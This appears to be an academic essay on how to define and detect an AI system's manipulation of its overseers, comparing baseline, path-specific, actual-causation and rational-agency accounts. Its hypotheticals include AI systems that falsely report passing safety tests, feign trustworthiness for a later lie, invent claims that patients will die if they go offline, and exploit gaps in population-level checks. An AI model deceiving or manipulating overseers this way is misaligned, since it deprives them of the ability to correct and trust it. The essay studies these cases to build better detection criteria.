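This shows how easily a reasonable-looking baseline can go wrong, though it has no bearing on sim, which fails for separate reasons. Experiments could catch such errors, but Wilbin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, reports that essentially no empirical work has tested Harms's approach to corrigibility.

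### A tutor with no reason to teach

The incentive version stops the tutor from gaining by changing the overseer's mind, which is nearly as bad for a tutor as a penalty would be.

The path-specific objective scores an action as U(a, Z(a₀)), with the delicate state Z held at the value it would have had under the default action a₀. Suppose a tutor's reward is a student's test mark, and Z is the student's beliefs. The student would get 80 after a clear lesson, 55 after a muddled one and 40 after none. If the default is no lesson, the objective gives every lesson a score of 40, because it calculates the mark using the beliefs the student would have had without being taught. The tutor therefore has no reason to prefer the clear lesson, and if there is any penalty for computing time, its best policy is to say nothing.

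Sahbane and colleagues found the same thing in their reporting game, where every report became equally good. Farquhar and colleagues designed the objective for systems that have another job, such as recommending videos, but a tutor has no other job.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes that an AI should try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not try to affect what they conclude. A designer using path-specific objectives could apply this by treating the student's understanding as robust and the student's conclusion as delicate. The clear lesson then scores 80 again, and the tutor gains nothing from the student becoming a vegetarian or cancelling a launch.

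This is probably the best version of the objective for teaching, but it works better in some subjects than in others. A student can fully understand the case for utilitarianism and still reject it, but a student who accepts the premises of a proof and follows every step without believing the result has not really understood the proof. A test of understanding in mathematics will therefore also reward agreement. Explaining the safety problem falls somewhere between these two cases. If the overseer doubts that the fault is serious, the examiner has to decide whether the overseer has missed something or just weighs the risk differently. An examiner who counts all doubt as confusion gives the tutor a reason to remove the doubt.

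Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AGI, meaning general AI that runs on algorithms similar to those of the human brain. He argues that such a system can't explain something new and unintuitive unless it cares whether the listener understands it. Without that, he expects its explanations to be useless or impossible to follow. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover true things, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. For this he wants a system like a disagreeable nerd, one that notices where people are confused and works out how to correct their misunderstanding. Such a system is optimising for what its listeners believe, and he points out that beliefs and desires are entangled.

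Other kinds of explainer may not have to care during the lesson itself, because the caring can happen beforehand. A textbook doesn't care about anything, but someone wrote it, and the good ones usually went through drafts that confused earlier students. A designer might do something similar by having people judge each explanation in advance, as in the method Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested in 2025. The system would then maximise the judges' forecast rather than the student's eventual belief. This would work well enough for standard material, but less well for the case Byrnes has in mind, a safety problem that the judges don't understand either.

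If he is right about brain-like systems, the incentive criterion misclassifies the good teachers among them in particular. A tutor that cares whether the student understands has a control incentive over the student's beliefs, so the criterion counts it as a manipulator. The criterion would not count a tutor that recites the same lecture to everyone and doesn't care whether anyone follows it.

### Free will and the good predictor

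The rational-agency account doesn't count the system's response to either of the overseer's requests as manipulation. The system gave relevant arguments, and the overseer assessed them. On Noggle's version, what matters is whether the system was trying to improve or degrade the overseer's position for making the decision, and it was plainly trying to improve it. The account also allows the system to explain how a propaganda campaign works, regardless of what the campaign would have achieved.

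Byrnes doubts that this verdict is well founded. He thinks people rely on mistaken intuitions about free will to distinguish counsel from manipulation. People experience their desires as uncaused, and the more fully they can explain a choice by its causes, the less it seems to be their own. For example, someone who learns that a hormone from an empty stomach made them want food may feel slightly like a puppet.

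In Byrnes's analysis, manipulation is what people perceive when they trace an action back to someone else's will. In his example, Ahmed presses a button because Bob has lied to him about what it does. It seems to people that Bob's will caused the button press and that Ahmed was his instrument. But Bob's wants have causes too, so tracing the chain back never reaches an uncaused will, and where people stop depends on their intuitions. Whether people call something "manipulation" also depends partly on whether they approve of it. Byrnes points to the self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, whose title uses "influence" rather than "manipulate."

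He expects the distinction to fade as a system gets better at predicting people. A programmer laying out a web page doesn't wonder whether the page is expressing itself, and a system that could predict people as reliably as the programmer predicts the page might come to see them similarly. It might still want not to manipulate anyone, but that motive might not rule anything out, because the system could describe whatever it did as helpful advice.

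The philosophy course shows where better prediction matters. Suppose there are two honest ways to teach it, and the overseer will become a Kantian if they read Kant first and a utilitarian if they read Bentham first. A human teacher doesn't know this and chooses an order for ordinary reasons, such as chronology. A system that does know can't choose an order without also choosing the overseer's moral philosophy. Even if it tossed a coin, it would be deciding to leave the overseer's values to chance.

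Several commenters think Byrnes gives up too much. One describes Bob's trick without mentioning free will. In this description, one party predictably causes another to hold false beliefs, and the other acts on them in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes answers that ideas about free will still affect how people think about such cases, and that he meant only to leave open whether a precise definition exists. The commenter's description works for Ahmed and the button, but it can't be used to decide the order of the philosophy course, because neither order gives the overseer a false belief.

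Another commenter points out that many philosophers think free will is compatible with determinism. This seems the stronger reply to Byrnes's main argument. The rational-agency account requires people to respond to reasons, and a process can do that even if someone can predict it perfectly. Anyone can predict what a calculator will display, but the display still depends on the sum. Similarly, a teacher may be certain that a sound proof will convince a student who would have rejected an unsound one, and that student is still responding to reasons. But prediction does give the teacher control over which sound arguments the student meets and in what order, and a definition based only on how each argument works barely covers that control.

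One proposed test for this kind of control is whether an observer can predict the outcome without knowing who the listener is. If a system's goal is for everyone to love pink ponies, it will tailor its arguments so that every listener ends up loving them. If it is giving counsel, the outcome depends on what the listener is like. The test suits the philosophy course, where a good teacher's students end up disagreeing with one another, but not arithmetic, where a good teacher brings everyone to the same answers. The commenter who proposed the test allows that people sometimes converge because the advice was helpful, but an observer then needs some other way to tell helpful convergence from control.

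The most ambitious reply is an argument that a natural definition of manipulation must exist, though it doesn't supply one. A general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, the whole system would keep losing track of its goals. So any such mind must have a way to keep its parts from manipulating one another. Byrnes replies that human thinking is more like studying a large painting, looking at one patch at a time while keeping the rest in view. His critic answers that people do get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. If that happens often, human minds work without a reliable safeguard, which weakens the case that intelligence requires one.

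### What the overseer would conclude after ideal reflection

Byrnes also considers a baseline that is more promising for teaching than the null policy. It asks what the person would eventually work out alone, with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI gives counsel if it moves the person towards that conclusion and manipulates if it moves them away. Write B* for the conclusion. A policy's effect is then

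d( P(B | do(π₀)), B* ) − d( P(B | do(π)), B* )

which is positive for counsel and negative for manipulation.

Suppose ideal reflection would lead the overseer to care about animals. The philosophy course raises the probability that it does from 20% to 60%, which shortens the distance to B* from 0.8 to 0.4, so the course counts as counsel with a score of 0.4. Suppose too that on reflection the overseer would not value loyalty to a party leader above everything else. Explaining the propaganda campaign reduces the distance from 0.7 to 0.2 and scores 0.5. Measuring against B* therefore removes both false positives that the null policy produced.

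But the formula still depends only on where the person ends up. A film with faked slaughterhouse footage that also raised the probability to 60% would score the same 0.4. Under this baseline, any trick counts as counsel if it leads to the correct conclusion, even when a system frightens the tired overseer out of a mistaken shutdown. Honest teaching can also count as manipulation. A first course in philosophy often makes people sceptical about everything for a while, and a student who would recover with more reflection is temporarily further from B* than before the course.

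Byrnes also worries that a person with infinite time might go mad, and that people might reflect their way to conclusions nobody would welcome. It isn't clear how many would arrive at true beliefs. A system with this goal might also ignore what its overseer says now, on the grounds that it knows what they would say eventually. Harms describes a man who wishes he wanted to exercise, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to make him want to. According to Harms, a corrigible system would leave the man's brain alone even if his distrust is unjustified. A system that follows ideal reflection would leave it alone only if his distrust would survive that reflection.

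The overseer who becomes a Kantian or a utilitarian depending on the reading list poses a different problem, because B* may not exist for them. A commenter summarises, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that tries to handle such cases by consulting many of the overseer's possible future selves. The system considers every action it might take and the future self that would result from each. It takes an action only if these selves, who can all question an honest AI, collectively approve of it. If one action is to show an irresistibly persuasive advertisement for paperclips, the self who saw it may be delighted, but most of the others will learn that showing it leads to a world full of paperclips, and they will outvote that self.

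The commenter works through an example like the reading list. An AI can show someone a series of experiences, each of which shifts how much they care about cats compared with dogs. The first shifts them by a half in either direction, the next by a quarter, and so on. If every sequence is equally likely, the person's possible future selves are spread evenly from −1 to +1 and average out to where the person started, so the AI can't use the order to push them either way. But suppose one powerful experience moves people towards cats by 1, and none moves them towards dogs. If half the future selves have had it, the average moves by 0.5. If a tenth have, it moves by 0.1. Somebody has to decide how much weight each possible future gets, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline.

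A different commenter starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should normally defer to their own future opinions. People make exceptions for opinions they will hold when drunk or after someone has gaslit them. The commenter calls a change of mind legitimate if the person, looking ahead, would defer to the self they would become. Many people refuse heroin, although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate.

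The overseer can ask whether they would trust the judgement of the person they will be after the course. Most people would say yes for an honest philosophy course, even without knowing which philosophy they will come to favour, and no for the faked film. This criterion doesn't require an uncaused will or an endpoint of infinite reflection, and unlike the formula with B*, it depends on how the change comes about. Byrnes finds it helpful but thinks "legitimate" is a label for a complicated mixture of human wishes and not a precise definition.

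The overseer can also misjudge what they are agreeing to. Another commenter notes that a fair number of people choose a therapist or coach, expect to be glad of the changes, and later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them. An overseer who signs up for a philosophy course makes the same kind of prediction before knowing what is in the course.

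## A deceived overseer who would have decided the same way anyway

An AI system falsely tells its overseer that it passed last week's safety tests. The overseer believes it and lets the system keep running. If the system had said nothing, a colleague would have told the overseer the same lie, and the overseer would have made the same decision. Most people would say the system manipulated the overseer. Under the baseline account it did not, because the overseer would have made the same decision under the reference policy.

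Philosophers call this pattern preemption, because one cause acts before a backup cause that would have had the same effect. In overdetermination, both causes operate and either would have been enough. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) uses a standard example of preemption, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. David Lewis used such cases to argue that something can cause an effect that would have happened without it, and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe this conclusion as universally accepted.

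### A lie with a backup

Let M be 1 if the system lies and 0 if it stays silent. Let C be 1 if the colleague lies, and A be 1 if the overseer approves. The colleague lies only if the system doesn't, and the overseer approves after hearing the lie from either of them:

C = 1 − M

A = 1 if M = 1 or C = 1, and otherwise A = 0

The system lies, so the colleague says nothing and the overseer approves. Under the null policy, the system would say nothing, the colleague would lie instead, and the overseer would still approve. The total effect of the system's lie on the decision is therefore 1 − 1 = 0. The effect on the overseer's belief is also zero, because the overseer ends up believing the same falsehood in both cases.

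A path-specific effect looks more promising because it separates the system's direct influence on the overseer from the route through the colleague, but the standard version also gives zero. It holds the colleague's behavior as it would be under the reference action, which is the system staying silent. In that case the colleague lies, so the overseer approves whether the system lies or not. The result changes only if the colleague is held to what they actually did, which was to stay silent.

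| Effect | Colleague | Approval if the system lies | Approval if it is silent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Free to respond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard path-specific | Lies, as under the null policy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Path-specific at actual values | Silent, as in fact | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lie's total effect is zero because its two effects cancel out. It convinces the overseer (+1), but it also keeps the colleague from telling a lie that would have worked too (−1).

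The incentive version gives the same wrong answer if the colleague is always ready to lie, because the system gets its approval either way and gains nothing by changing the overseer's belief. But if the colleague is ready in only one conversation out of ten and the system can't tell which, silence earns 0.1 on average and lying earns 1, so the system has a control incentive. By that criterion it is a manipulator in all ten conversations, including the one where the colleague was waiting. The incentive version can therefore identify a lie that preempts a backup, as long as the backup is unreliable.

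The definition of intention that Sahbane and colleagues use has the same limit. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been content with a different policy if the outcome had been guaranteed. The weak player in their signalling game would stop bluffing if it knew nobody would attack, so it intends to prevent the attack. If an AI system's colleague is certain to lie, approval is guaranteed, so the desire for approval can't explain why the system lied instead of staying silent.

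### Holding the colleague silent

Philosophers met this problem earlier in their work on harm. The most widely accepted definition says that an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this definition into a formula:

harm = E[ max(0, U(y*) − U(y)) ]

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is the outcome that would have followed from some default action, and U is the value of each outcome to the person. The expectation E averages over whatever remains uncertain about y* once the actual events are known. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count.

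One test case from Richens and colleagues has the same equations as the overseer model. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues solve this with path-specific harm. The modeller chooses which causal routes to include, and every variable on the excluded routes keeps its actual value. If the route through Eve is excluded, she doesn't rob Bob in the comparison, because she didn't actually rob him. Without Alice's theft, Bob keeps his clubs, so the harm is 1.

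To apply this to the overseer, we can replace Bob's welfare with the overseer's approval, make silence the default, and exclude the route from the system's message to the colleague. This gives the effect of 1 in the last row of the table. The same procedure makes sense in more ordinary cases. Richens and colleagues describe a badly designed drug trial in which the patients who don't get the drug receive extra care instead. To measure how much good the drug itself does, we would correct for the extra care, which corresponds to the colleague's lie in the overseer model.

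The modeller still has to supply both a default action and a list of routes. Richens and colleagues argue that no single rule for choosing routes works in every case. They give two stories with the same causal graph. In one, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which happens to stop Eve from stealing both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him to spare him the torture. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting. To get both results, the modeller must exclude the route through Eve in the robbery and include it in the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets modellers tailor the result, and want a more principled way of choosing.

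A natural rule for manipulation is to count only influence that goes directly from the influencer's message to the target's mind, not through other people. This works for the overseer, but it would not count a system as manipulative if it gave the colleague false test results and let the colleague pass them on, since all its influence would then go through someone else. The rule would need an exception for people the system uses as instruments, and somebody would have to decide when a system has used a person that way.

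The default action matters most when the system does nothing. Suppose the colleague lies first, and the system knows the truth but keeps quiet. If the default is silence, the system's effect is zero, because it acted as it would have by default. If the default is reporting the test results, the overseer would have refused, and the effect of silence is 1. Richens and colleagues make the same point with the example of a woman who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the clubs are hers, she has failed to benefit him, but if she is a shop clerk and he has already paid, she has harmed him. Whether an AI adviser is more like the owner or the clerk depends on its duties, which a causal graph doesn't contain.

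### Replacing the comparison with a definition of causation

Beckers and colleagues keep the idea that harm involves a comparison, but they replace the test of whether someone "would have been better off" with a formal definition of actual causation, meaning that one particular event caused another. In their example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp when nearby rebels are about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, but the drone plainly harmed them.

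Applied to the overseer, their definition says that the system's lying rather than staying silent caused approval rather than refusal if three conditions hold:

- the system did lie and the overseer did approve
- there is some set of other variables such that, with those variables held at their actual values, silence would have led to refusal
- the cause includes nothing unnecessary

The colleague's behaviour is such a set. If the colleague is held silent, the overseer approves only if the system lies, so the lie caused the approval. The calculation is the same as for path-specific harm, but the modeller no longer has to choose a path, because the definition accepts any such set of variables.

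The model must be detailed enough to contain a set of variables that, when held fixed, makes the outcome depend on its cause. Beckers and colleagues show this with a story in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. If the model records only the heart attack, the cannonball's arrival and the death, the death does not depend on the heart attack, whichever variables are held fixed. So they add separate variables for his heart stopping and for the cannonball killing him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack. A model of an overseer who receives several messages would likewise have to record which message convinced the overseer, as well as who sent a message.

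To define harm, Beckers and colleagues add a default utility, roughly how well off the person was entitled to be. An action harms the person only if it caused an outcome below this level rather than a better one. Suppose refusing to let an unsafe system run is worth 1 to the overseer, approving it is worth 0, and the default is 1. The lie then harms the overseer. But if the system is safe and approval is the better decision, the outcome meets the default and the same lie does no harm.

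Manipulation need not harm anyone, so a definition of it can drop the default utility and keep only the requirement that the influence actually caused the decision. The definition still compares the influence with another action, so the result depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. Beckers and colleagues discuss a woman who breaks a drowning swimmer's arm while pulling the swimmer out of a river. The dispute over whether she harmed the swimmer is partly about whether a rescue without a broken arm was possible.

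Richens and colleagues object that an action can be an actual cause of a bad outcome without being harmful. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. The soldier would have died either way, because one enemy sharpshooter would have shot him if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death. They accept this, but think the officer only failed to benefit the soldier and did not harm him. An honest AI system could be in the officer's position. If it warns the overseer, one colleague will discredit the warning, and if it stays silent, another will lie. Its silence would then count as a cause of the overseer's approval, even though no warning could have prevented it. Under a definition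 that required only causation, that silence would be manipulation.

Honest influence also causes decisions. The explanation of a safety problem that led an overseer to cancel a launch was an actual cause of the cancellation. A definition based on actual causation instead of a plain counterfactual would correctly count the preempted lie as manipulation, but it would still wrongly count teaching. To exclude teaching, the definition would also need a condition on how the influence works, which the rational-agency account supplies.

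### When both lies reach the overseer

Now suppose the colleague lies whatever the system does, and either the colleague's lie or the system's would have been enough to get the overseer's approval. Holding the colleague's behavior fixed at what actually happened no longer helps, because the colleague actually lied. The overseer would have approved even without the system's lie, so every effect in the table becomes zero.

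Under the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, the two lies together caused the approval, and each lie is part of that cause but not a cause by itself. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) presents an earlier version that also allows other variables to be held at values they did not actually have. In its example, a forest fire starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Without the lightning, the fire would have depended on the match, and without the match, it would have depended on the lightning, so each counts as a cause. Under that version, each lie also counts as a cause of the approval.

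A rule against manipulation by AI systems should at least cover a system that was only part of the cause of a decision. Otherwise, if two systems told an overseer the same lie, each could escape the rule by showing that the other's lie would have been enough to get the overseer's approval.

It isn't always obvious whether a case is preemption or overdetermination. If the system and the colleague both email the lie to the overseer, who approves after reading only one email, the unread lie was preempted. If the overseer read both, the two emails overdetermined the decision. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that a possible cause should be regarded as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was, and finds that the two main theories in this tradition violate this principle. If there is no record of which emails the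 overseer read, an investigator who followed the principle would not clear the system just because the colleague's email might have preempted the system's.

### A reference policy that tells the same lie

Sometimes the backup is the reference policy itself. Suppose a company compares a new version of its system with the version already in use, and both falsely tell overseers that the safety tests went well. The distance between the two versions is zero, and so is the path-specific effect, because there is no colleague to hold silent.

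Beckers and colleagues raise this problem against the formula for harm. A doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, then under the formula the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and no action is harmful compared with itself. Finding out whether the drug hurt the patient requires comparing giving the drug with not giving it.

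This answer works well for the doctor, and the company could likewise compare its new version with silence. But a company that uses its current version as the reference usually does so because it trusts that version. Sahbane and colleagues' shield has the same weakness. It checks each new policy for deception relative to a reference policy, and a better policy that passes becomes the new reference. If the first reference policy's output already included the lie, the check would find no intention to deceive in a new policy that repeated it. They therefore start from a policy already known to be safe.

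### Opposite effects in an average

Influence can also change many individual decisions without changing the average. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. But the first harms nobody, while the second kills people who would have recovered without it, and they make up 10% of all patients treated.

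The formula for harm distinguishes the two treatments because it counts losses separately from gains. The safer treatment saves 30% of all patients from death and kills none who would otherwise have lived. The other saves 40% and kills 10%. A comparison of recovery rates shows only the net gain, which is 30% for both.

Suppose half of all overseers would approve under the null policy, and half approve after talking to the system. The rates would be the same whether the system changed nobody's decision or reversed every one. Unlike the preempted lie, a reversal changes what an individual overseer decides, but comparing approval rates across the population misses it.

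Dividing the overseers into groups can reveal part of the influence. If approval rises from 20% to 80% among cautious overseers and falls from 80% to 20% among an equal number of bold ones, the average stays at 50% even though at least 60% of each group changed their decisions. To find this, the tester has to guess that caution matters, and a system that adapts its lies to each person could exploit differences that nobody has recorded.

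*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies a similar problem among experts who make predictions with the help of a system. The system harms an expert who would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. Observational data can't identify how often this happens without further assumptions, but under certain assumptions they can bound it.

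### Lies that fail

Suppose there is no colleague, and the overseer sees through the system's lie and refuses, as they would have done if it had said nothing. The total effect is zero, and so is every path-specific effect. Appealing to actual causation doesn't make the lie count as manipulation either, because the lie didn't cause the refusal. Oddly, the effect version would count the lie as manipulation if it made the overseer so angry that they shut down a system they would otherwise have approved, since that decision differs from the baseline, but not if the overseer merely ignored it.

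Philosophers disagree about whether a failed attempt to manipulate someone counts as manipulation. Some definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including those by Whitfield and Noggle, define manipulation as an attempt, so a lie counts whether or not anyone believes it. Others, such as the hidden-influence definition, require that the influence affect someone. The rational-agency account in its basic form also requires an effect, because a lie that the overseer rejects has neither bypassed nor subverted their reasoning.

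Todd distinguishes manipulating someone from acting manipulatively. Neuroscientists who control a man's desires through a chip in his brain manipulate him, but they aren't manipulative in the ordinary sense of having a manipulative personality. A failed lie seems to be the reverse, since the liar acts manipulatively without manipulating anyone. People would also ordinarily say that the system tried to manipulate the overseer. The judgement that it did manipulate the overseer is therefore not very firm, and it would be harsh to count this case as a clear false negative against either account.

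A practical rule should still cover failed attempts, because a lie that one overseer sees through may convince the next. Failed lies are also some of the easiest to find, since the target noticed something wrong. The incentive version handles these cases well, because if lying works on enough other overseers, the system has a control incentive even when one sceptical overseer isn't fooled.

### Good reasons and a trick together

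Under the rational-agency account, the preempted lie is manipulation because the system gave the overseer a false belief about the tests and the overseer reasoned from it. This is true whether or not a colleague was waiting outside the door. It is also true if the reference policy lies too, or if the effects on different overseers cancel out.

Even so, the account still involves a comparison if, as Noggle holds, a manipulator is someone who tries to make a person's thinking worse than it already is. The preempted lie shows that "already" has to mean before the influence. If the comparison were with what the overseer would have believed without the system, the same problem would return, because the colleague would have lied to the overseer anyway.

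The account has more trouble when good reasons and a trick would each be enough to produce the same decision. Suppose the system shows the overseer accurate test logs and also falsely claims that patients will die if it goes offline. The overseer approves, and either alone would have been enough. Renzo's definition covers people who do the right thing for the wrong reason, so to apply it we have to know whether the overseer approved because of the logs or the false claim.

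This is a question about actual causation inside the overseer's mind, with the same structure as the forest fire example. The logs and the story are each only part of the cause under the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, but each is a cause under the earlier definition. Sometimes a further fact settles the question, such as that the overseer decided after reading the logs and never got to the story. But if the overseer read both and weighed them together, there may be no fact about which one determined the decision. So the rational-agency account still needs the theory of causation, though less often than the baseline account does and for events that are harder to observe.

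### Strudler's counterfactual

In *Deception Unraveled* (2005), Alan Strudler counts an influence as manipulation if the steps by which it changes someone's behaviour would not work on a person who knew about them. His definition therefore depends on what would have happened if the target had known what was going on, whereas the baseline account depends on what would have happened if the influencer had behaved differently.

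This works better for the preempted lie. The colleague speaks only if the system stays silent, so here the colleague says nothing. The overseer would have refused if they had known the system was lying. Their approval depended on not knowing this, so the lie counts as manipulation even though they would also have approved if the system had stayed silent.

The problem returns if a more attentive colleague is watching the conversation, ready to tell a different and more convincing lie if the overseer catches the system lying. The overseer would then approve whether or not they were aware of the system's lie. Strudler could reply that if the overseer had caught the lie, the system's own chain of events would have failed and a different chain would have produced the approval. That seems right, but it requires a way to identify which chain actually produced the approval, and the plain counterfactual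 doesn't provide one.

Under this definition, the system that combined accurate logs with an invented story also did not manipulate the overseer, if the logs would still have persuaded an overseer who knew the story was false. Some people will accept this result because the overseer had good reasons and would have stood by the decision. Others will say that the system did manipulate the overseer and was lucky that the facts supported the decision. Strudler can allow for the second view, because he claims only that his condition is sufficient for manipulation, not that it is necessary.

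### Whether it matters if nothing changed

A defender of the baseline account could accept all of these cases and reply that manipulation matters less when it changes nothing. The overseer was going to approve anyway, so the lie left nobody worse off. If a rule is meant to prevent bad outcomes, it doesn't need to catch such lies.

This reply has some merit. A regulator with limited time should probably start with systems that change decisions, and a court setting compensation has reason to ask what the victim lost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, harm to the target adds to the wrong of manipulation, but few if any people defend the view that harm is all that makes it wrong.

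The reply is weakest as a guide to training. Suppose nine workplaces in ten have a dishonest colleague who is ready to lie to the overseer. Overseers would approve 90% of the time under the null policy and always approve after the system lies, so the distance is 0.1. If only one workplace in ten has such a colleague, the distance is 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.3, the system passes where colleagues are mostly dishonest and fails where they are mostly honest, although it tells the same lie everywhere. The effect version therefore permits an AI system to deceive overseers more when other people deceive them more, which is when they most need an honest adviser.

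The reply is stronger when the lie prevents something worse. Suppose the system lies to get approval for one more day, and this stops the colleague from talking the overseer into permanent approval. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an autonomous car steers its driver into a safety fence to avoid a much worse crash. They say the car harmed the driver but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. The manufacturer can then argue that the harm was justified. Someone could defend the one-day lie in the same way, while admitting that the system manipulated the overseer.

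## Persuading people with true facts and good arguments

An AI system could give its overseer sound advice and accurate reports for two months, but only because it expects to need the overseer's trust for a later lie. It would be deceiving the overseer about its purposes without having lied yet. The overseer reasons well throughout and comes to trust the system on good evidence. On the rational-agency account, this looks like rational persuasion, because the advice neither bypassed nor subverted the overseer's reasoning, but many people would call it manipulation. Gorin (2014) uses a human version of this case in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* to argue that the account is false.

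### The inference and the counterexamples

Gorin traces the appeal of the rational-agency account partly to a line of reasoning that runs roughly as follows:

1. Manipulation is wrong, at least unless something outweighs the wrong.
2. Rational persuasion is permissible, and even admirable.
3. So rational persuasion is never manipulation.
4. Rational persuasion engages the target's rational capacities.
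5. So manipulation must bypass or subvert those capacities.

Step 3 follows only if rational persuasion is always permissible, but people can use it for bad ends. Even if step 3 were true, step 5 wouldn't follow, because some influence might engage a person's reasoning without being rational persuasion. Gorin also rejects step 1, since he thinks some manipulation isn't wrong at all. But most of his argument consists of counterexamples to successively wider readings of "bypass or subvert".

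A politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious votes is a counterexample to the claim that manipulation bypasses reasoning, if bypassing means leaving the target's reasoning out altogether. His plan depends on voters inferring that he is like them.

Gorin gives an example which suggests that manipulation need not interfere with reasoning in the way that stirring up fear does. A doctor has already decided not to give a ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment, and wants her to turn it down herself. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, instead of saying that 90% do, and she refuses. He exploits a bias she already had but doesn't otherwise disturb her thinking.

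A defender can reply that the doctor stopped her reasoning from serving her own ends. In Gorin's next case, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James gives him the best arguments for atheism, hoping they will lead Jacques to kill himself, and they do. Jacques reasoned consistently from his own beliefs. One could still object that those beliefs were mistaken and that reasoning should lead people to do what they really have reason to do, a position close to Renzo's.

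Gorin gives two cases against this widest reading. In the first, the false friend gives good advice for two months to prepare for a lie, but has to leave the country before telling it. In the second, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She adopts popular positions on everything else, argues for them well and wins, although most of her voters oppose her climate policies. Gorin stipulates that the popular positions are also correct, so people who voted for her platform had good reasons.

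I find these two cases less decisive than Gorin does, because both influencers hide something. The friend's target wrongly believes that the advice comes from goodwill, and a false belief is a faulty mental state on Noggle's account. A defender can therefore say that the good arguments were persuasion and the concealment was manipulation. Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* includes a case without concealment, in which someone openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink in order to beat them to a promotion. But the temptation works through a compulsion, which the rational-agency account already covers. To refute the view that all manipulation either deceives or subverts, Gorin would need a case with good reasons, no compulsion and nothing hidden. If James had said he was after the money and then made the same arguments, his conduct would still be appalling, but it would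 be much less clearly manipulation.

### Influence that doesn't track reasons

Gorin proposes instead that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. Someone trying to persuade a listener rationally will normally stop if they notice that their argument is unsound, even if the listener is about to agree. A manipulator has no such motive to stop. If the manipulator's target ends up doing the right thing, Gorin calls this "normative luck".

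This can happen in several ways. A swindler knows that the victim has no good reason to hand over the money. A false friend gives people good reasons for what they do, but only to gain their trust. A doctor who frames statistics so that a patient chooses a helpful treatment cares about the patient's reasons, but picks the framing only because it works. Gorin calls this last case paternalistic manipulation, and he thinks it may be justified when the target can't respond to reasons, as with a drunk man holding a gun.

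Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* looks only at why the manipulator chooses a method. He thinks manipulators are careless, in that revealing reasons to the target isn't why they choose their method. A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to recognise and act on them. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Klenk's version of Gorin's candidate is a politician who gives good arguments for protecting the environment, but only because voters care about the issue.

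Klenk states this as two conditions, and says that an influencer who violates either one manipulates:

- if the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one
- the method the influencer chooses does reveal reasons to the target

He adds the second condition because of an imaginary case in which the only way to influence Mr Spock is to send him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so the first condition alone would make it impossible to manipulate him. But proofs also satisfy the second condition, so adding it doesn't solve the problem. Taken literally, the second condition also counts a devoted teacher whose explanation confuses the class as a manipulator. The first condition expresses his idea better.

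Klenk objects to accounts like Gorin's, which say that to avoid manipulating someone, an influencer must care whether that person has good reason to do what the influencer wants. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine needn't care about the goals of everyone who walks past. This seems right, but the marketer passes Klenk's first condition only if he would have dropped the poster if it had been uninformative. A marketer who would have used any poster that sold the medicine is a manipulator on Klenk's account, even if the accurate poster sold best.

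### A counterfactual about the influencer

Both accounts suggest a test of the influencer: would they have said the same thing if the reasons had pointed the other way? Let R be the direction in which the reasons point and M the conclusion the system argues for. With d as the same kind of distance as before, the test measures

tracking = d( P(M | do(R = for)), P(M | do(R = against)) )

Testers could give many copies of a system its safety records, with half the copies seeing that it passed and half that it failed. If the system recommends its own continued operation in 95% of runs after a pass and 5% after a failure, its tracking score is the difference, 0.90. A system that does so in 95% of runs after a pass and 90% after a failure scores 0.05. A low score is the warning sign in this test, whereas the baseline test treats a large distance as the warning sign.

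When the safety tests go well, both systems might show the overseer the same accurate logs and win approval. The baseline test compares the overseer's decision with what they would have done without the logs, so it gives the same result for both systems. The difference between the systems shows only in runs where the safety tests fail.

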